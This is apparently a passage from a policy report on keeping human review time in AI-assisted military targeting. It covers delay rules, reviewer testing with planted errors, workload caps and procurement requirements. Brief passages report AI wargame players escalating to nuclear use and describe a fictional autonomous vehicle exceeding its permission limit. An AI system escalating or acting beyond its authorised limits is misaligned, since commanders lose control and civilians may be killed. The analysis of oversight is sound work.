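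League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result from a similar game. Their AI players avoided war in two versions of a border crisis, and used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times, and let the players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They say they don't know which difference from Payne's design mattered. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gives another reason for caution, citing research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions.

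None of these games isolates decision speed. An experiment could isolate it by giving two groups of players the same crisis, information and goals, but allowing one group 30 seconds per move and the other 30 minutes. Until someone runs such an experiment with enough players, the case for preserving time to deliberate rests mainly on history and on how much harm a mistake could do.

### Which tasks need speed?

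The value of a faster decision depends on what happens if it comes late, and on whether anyone can undo it.

| Value of speed | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It decides the outcome | Shooting down a missile, blocking a network intruder, hitting a launcher before it moves | The chance to act disappears within seconds or minutes |
| It helps a little | Planning tomorrow's air missions, ordering spare parts, sorting routine reports | Aircraft, transport or munitions usually set the pace |
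| Delay has value | Striking a building that will still be there tomorrow, attacking a car on thin evidence, retaliating against a nuclear power | More information may change the decision, and a mistake is permanent |

A task can move from one row to another during the same operation. A decision about a fixed radar can wait for another look, but not if bombers will fly past the radar in ten minutes. A missile launcher about to fire at a city needs a quick decision, whereas an empty one parked beside a hospital may not. A time limit based only on the type of target would treat both launchers the same way.

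## How could a requirement protect time for review?

Many targets will still be there in ten minutes, but a contract that specifies only speed gives a supplier no reason to leave those minutes for checking. Existing rules don't guarantee that time either. Britain's JSP 936 recommends expert checks on risky decisions but sets no minimum time for them, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves "appropriate levels" of human judgement undefined. More specific proposals range from a fixed delay before lethal force to tests of how many mistakes reviewers catch.

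### The five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. ARI made its case in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) and a shorter article, *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*. The delay would apply by default to non-urgent decisions about people and platforms such as ships or vehicles. Systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells would be exempt, since some have only milliseconds to act. Commanders could waive the delay for other missions if they notified Congress.

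ARI takes the number mainly from studies of drivers who resume control of automated cars, because there is little research on soldiers. It interprets them as showing that people need at least three seconds to understand a scene and gain little after about seven. But *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (Sester, Vollrath and Cheng, 2021) explains that earlier recommendations of three to five seconds came from expert drivers who were just waiting to take over. Drivers need longer to notice everything that matters. *Assessing Drivers' Situation Awareness in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) puts a safe handover at seven to ten seconds or more. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, cites manufacturers' data with average takeover times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, but a driver can take the wheel in a second without having noticed hazards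 such as a cyclist.

ARI also cites a finding that soldiers identified forces less well when position updates lagged by about ten seconds, and treats that lag as an upper limit on useful delay. But the finding concerns old data, which isn't a problem for a reviewer who thinks for ten seconds while watching a live display.

Five seconds is too short to verify most targets. West Point cadets had seven or ten seconds just to judge an aircraft by its wings and tail. The 20-second checks that Israeli officers described in Gaza were four times as long as ARI's minimum. A five-second delay could still stop an attack that nobody intended. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate step. A tactical director then ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically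 at another friendly aircraft. A five-second warning and a cancel button might have saved that aircraft.

The rule would do much less in a headquarters, where a team of 20 handling 1,000 targets an hour would already have 72 seconds of one person's time for each. The rule would also measure only elapsed time, so if a jet took an hour to reach a building, the strike would comply even if nobody had examined the target. ARI calls the delay a precondition for judgement and doesn't claim that it guarantees any. In its June letter to Congress, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), ARI asks for more, but less precisely, saying that a person must approve each target with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

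### Control over software that only advises

In debates about autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" usually means that a person understands what a weapon is doing and has a real chance to stop it. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) extends the idea to decision-support systems, where the person in charge must be able to judge whether the software's picture of the situation is correct, weigh its recommendation, foresee the likely effects and reject bad advice. To make this possible, it proposes clear responsibilities along the chain of command, training in scepticism about AI, and interfaces that slow down the most serious decisions.

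They separate time pressure that comes with the situation, as in a nuclear alert, from pressure that commanders create by demanding more targets. They doubt that AI will give leaders more time even in a nuclear alert, because somebody has to check its warning. If software cut detection from four minutes to one but added two minutes of checking, leaders would gain one minute instead of three. They offer no measurements, so the real gain could be larger or negative.

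Their standard covers the software that ARI's delay barely affects, but they don't explain how a tester would decide whether an officer meets it. The tester could, for example, show the officer a school that the software has labelled as a barracks and see whether the officer discovers the error.

Congress has considered a similar extension. The House Armed Services Committee's 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. By mid-October the full House had passed a version of the bill, while the Senate's version had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). One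 expert told Small Wars Journal (2026) that without ways to hold people accountable, the legislation might preserve only the appearance of human control.

### Moving the human decision earlier

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that direct control loses the speed that makes AI useful. They want the commander to set the mission, its limits and the acceptable risk, and let the machine decide how to carry it out, much as officers already delegate to subordinates. In their fictional example, a driverless vehicle taking an unconscious soldier to hospital must consult the commander about any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 percent detour, the radio fails, and the vehicle goes ahead without permission. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

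The vehicle's behaviour was sensible, because waiting might have killed the soldier. The same behaviour would be dangerous in a strike, where a drone that lost contact and exceeded its limits might kill people the commander would have spared. A general who sets a mission in the morning also can't check a building that software finds in the afternoon. This model therefore leaves most of the checking to the engineers who test the machine beforehand.

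*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, suggests a stricter limit, under which an accountable person may approve a class of fast actions in advance only if the organisation can reverse them soon enough. Disconnecting a suspicious computer for an hour qualifies, but a missile strike doesn't. Militaries would need an exception for shooting down incoming weapons, which is also irreversible.

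### Proportionality

An attack on a confirmed military target can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, worries that software will encourage commanders to treat this judgement as arithmetic. Some militaries already require higher-level approval only when expected civilian deaths reach a cutoff. An early estimate can also act as an anchor, so a commander who first sees "four deaths" may adjust too little when new information points to twelve.

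Dorsey recommends training throughout a system's life, safeguards to ensure that people make proportionality decisions, and international talks that cover decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. A buyer couldn't test a product against these aims as written. A testable version might require commanders to record their own view before the software shows its estimate. But a requirement that scored commanders against a "correct" number of deaths would repeat the mistake Dorsey describes. A safer test would measure the conditions for the judgement, such as how much time the commander had and how recent the evidence was.

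### Measuring the reviewers

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends replacing claims that a human is "in the loop" with tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to change the outcome. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists measures including the share of planted faults that reviewers catch and the length of the queue.

Airports already plant errors routinely, using software that inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and tells the screener afterwards. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must retrain, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Many countries require such a system. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, caution that some of the images look unrealistic. Screeners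 could then learn to spot the fakes without getting better at finding real weapons.

The nearest military equivalent is probably the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues, but about half of the advice in it was wrong, which would make most people suspicious. Planting errors less often is more realistic but takes longer. A reviewer who sees two planted errors a day needs 50 working days to see 100, and even then a measured catch rate of 80 percent would have a margin of error of about eight points. Exercises are a safer place to start than live operations, where a planted target with real coordinates could reach a weapon crew.

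Rejection rates are easier to collect, since software can log every decision, but they mean little without the machine's error rate. If 10 percent of recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject 1 percent, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. If they reject 10 percent, they may be catching every error or rejecting valid targets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of approvals and requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, so that approving isn't easier than rejecting. No military appears to publish its rejection rates for AI recommendations.

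A cap on the number of nominations per reviewer protects time more directly. American medical laboratories have had a similar cap for decades. Under federal rules, a technician who screens cervical smears for cancer may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours of work, which allows an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. A cap doesn't ensure that reviewers use the time well. There is also no public example of one for targeting.

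The Pentagon's targeting platform reportedly warned staff about old data before the strike on the school in Minab, and commanders bypassed the warnings. A stronger requirement would block approval until someone checked newer evidence or signed for an exception. The display also has to show when the evidence was collected. In 2012 the US National Transportation Safety Board warned pilots that weather radar images in the cockpit could be 15 to 20 minutes older than the age on the screen, because the display gave the age of the assembled image instead of the age of the radar scans. A targeting display could mislead in the same way if it showed when someone last reviewed a database entry. Staff reviewed the Minab site several times without correcting its label, so the review date might have looked reassuring.

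Finally, software could stop sending non-urgent recommendations when reviews fall behind. Air traffic managers similarly hold planes on the ground when controllers further along the route can't handle more. No military is publicly known to use such a pause in targeting.

Evidence that these measures would work in a headquarters is indirect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on human oversight of AI uses artificial tasks or is purely theoretical.

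### Rewriting a ten-second requirement

A tool could meet the requirement "The system shall recommend targets within ten seconds" by recommending every building on the map. The table gives a fuller version of the requirement for an imaginary headquarters with six reviewers, and all its numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Show each recommendation and its evidence within 10 seconds of the last sensor report | Time 500 cases that the supplier hasn't seen |
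| Accuracy | Fewer than 2 in 100 recommendations are wrong | Independent analysts mark 500 recommendations; at most four may be wrong |
| Review | Reviewers catch at least 80% of errors and reject at most 10% of sound recommendations | Ordinary crews work full shifts at wartime pace with 100 planted errors; they must catch at least 87 |
| Workload | At most 20 recommendations per reviewer per hour; non-urgent ones stop when 30 are waiting | Generate 200 non-urgent recommendations in an hour; the system may release at most 120 |
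| Data age | Show when a sensor last observed the target; block approval of a fixed site if its newest image is over 30 days old | Include 50 sites with old images, some with recently edited database entries; the system must block all 50 |

The pass marks are stricter than the requirements so that a tool or crew is unlikely to pass by luck. A tool with a true error rate of 2 percent would make four or fewer errors in 500 cases only about 3 percent of the time. Crews with a true catch rate of 80 percent would catch 87 or more out of 100 about 5 percent of the time. A system that just met both standards would let four errors past review in every 1,000 recommendations (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.2), whereas the original sentence sets no limit on such errors.

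Twenty recommendations an hour gives a reviewer three minutes for each. Rather than guessing that figure, a real buyer should test crews at one, three and ten minutes per target and choose the shortest time in which they still catch the required share of errors. The same trial would give Congress a better basis for a legal minimum review time than studies of drivers.

A tool's accuracy alone may not show how much work it creates for people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of cases with one system and 29.6 percent with the other. Over 1,000 cases, the difference is 96 reviews, or nearly five hours at three minutes each.

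The headquarters would also need a faster procedure for targets that will move or fire before a three-minute check ends. Whether a target qualifies should depend on the time available, and the software should log each use of the procedure.

### What could go wrong

Some targets would escape during the review. Suppose software recommends striking 100 suspected mobile launchers and is wrong about two, and ten drive away while reviewers work. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, they prevent one or two wrongful strikes, but about ten launchers survive to fire. A commander could reasonably skip that review. If the software were wrong about ten of the 100, the same review would prevent eight wrongful strikes, and the choice would be much harder. Requirements should therefore change as tools improve. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that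 AI planning tools need oversight from Congress, but that the challenge would be loosening restrictions in time.

Exceptions could also weaken the requirement. ARI's delay would have little effect if a commander could waive it for a whole campaign, so the length of a waiver matters as much as the length of the delay.

People also adapt to whatever testers count. Staff could leave a recommendation open while they do something else, reject a few at random, or nominate a compound of ten buildings as one target to stay under the cap. Combining several measures makes this harder, because idle minutes don't raise the catch rate and random rejections discard sound targets. Someone outside both the unit and the company should write the planted errors and keep them secret. The Pentagon's independent test office would be a natural choice if it had enough people.

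Militaries also have good reasons to keep the numbers secret. An enemy who knew that recommendations stop when 30 are waiting for review could set out 40 decoys to trigger the pause. A defence ministry could publish the types of measure it uses and show the results to legislators or auditors, whom the public would have to trust.

The hardest objection is that opponents may not accept such limits. ARI concedes that a five-second delay would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed, but answers that American systems already work with communication delays and that Aegis and Patriot leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene. That argument is reasonable for a five-second delay but weak for a three-minute review. A better argument for longer reviews is that many approved targets have to wait for aircraft anyway, so three more minutes of checking would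 do little harm.

Where seconds decide the outcome, a country that limits only itself may lose people and equipment. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a binding treaty, but they recognise that relations between the major powers are poor and suggest national doctrine and military manuals as the second-best option. A treaty would also be hard to enforce, because the best evidence of how long officers spend on each target is in classified logs that few governments would show a rival.
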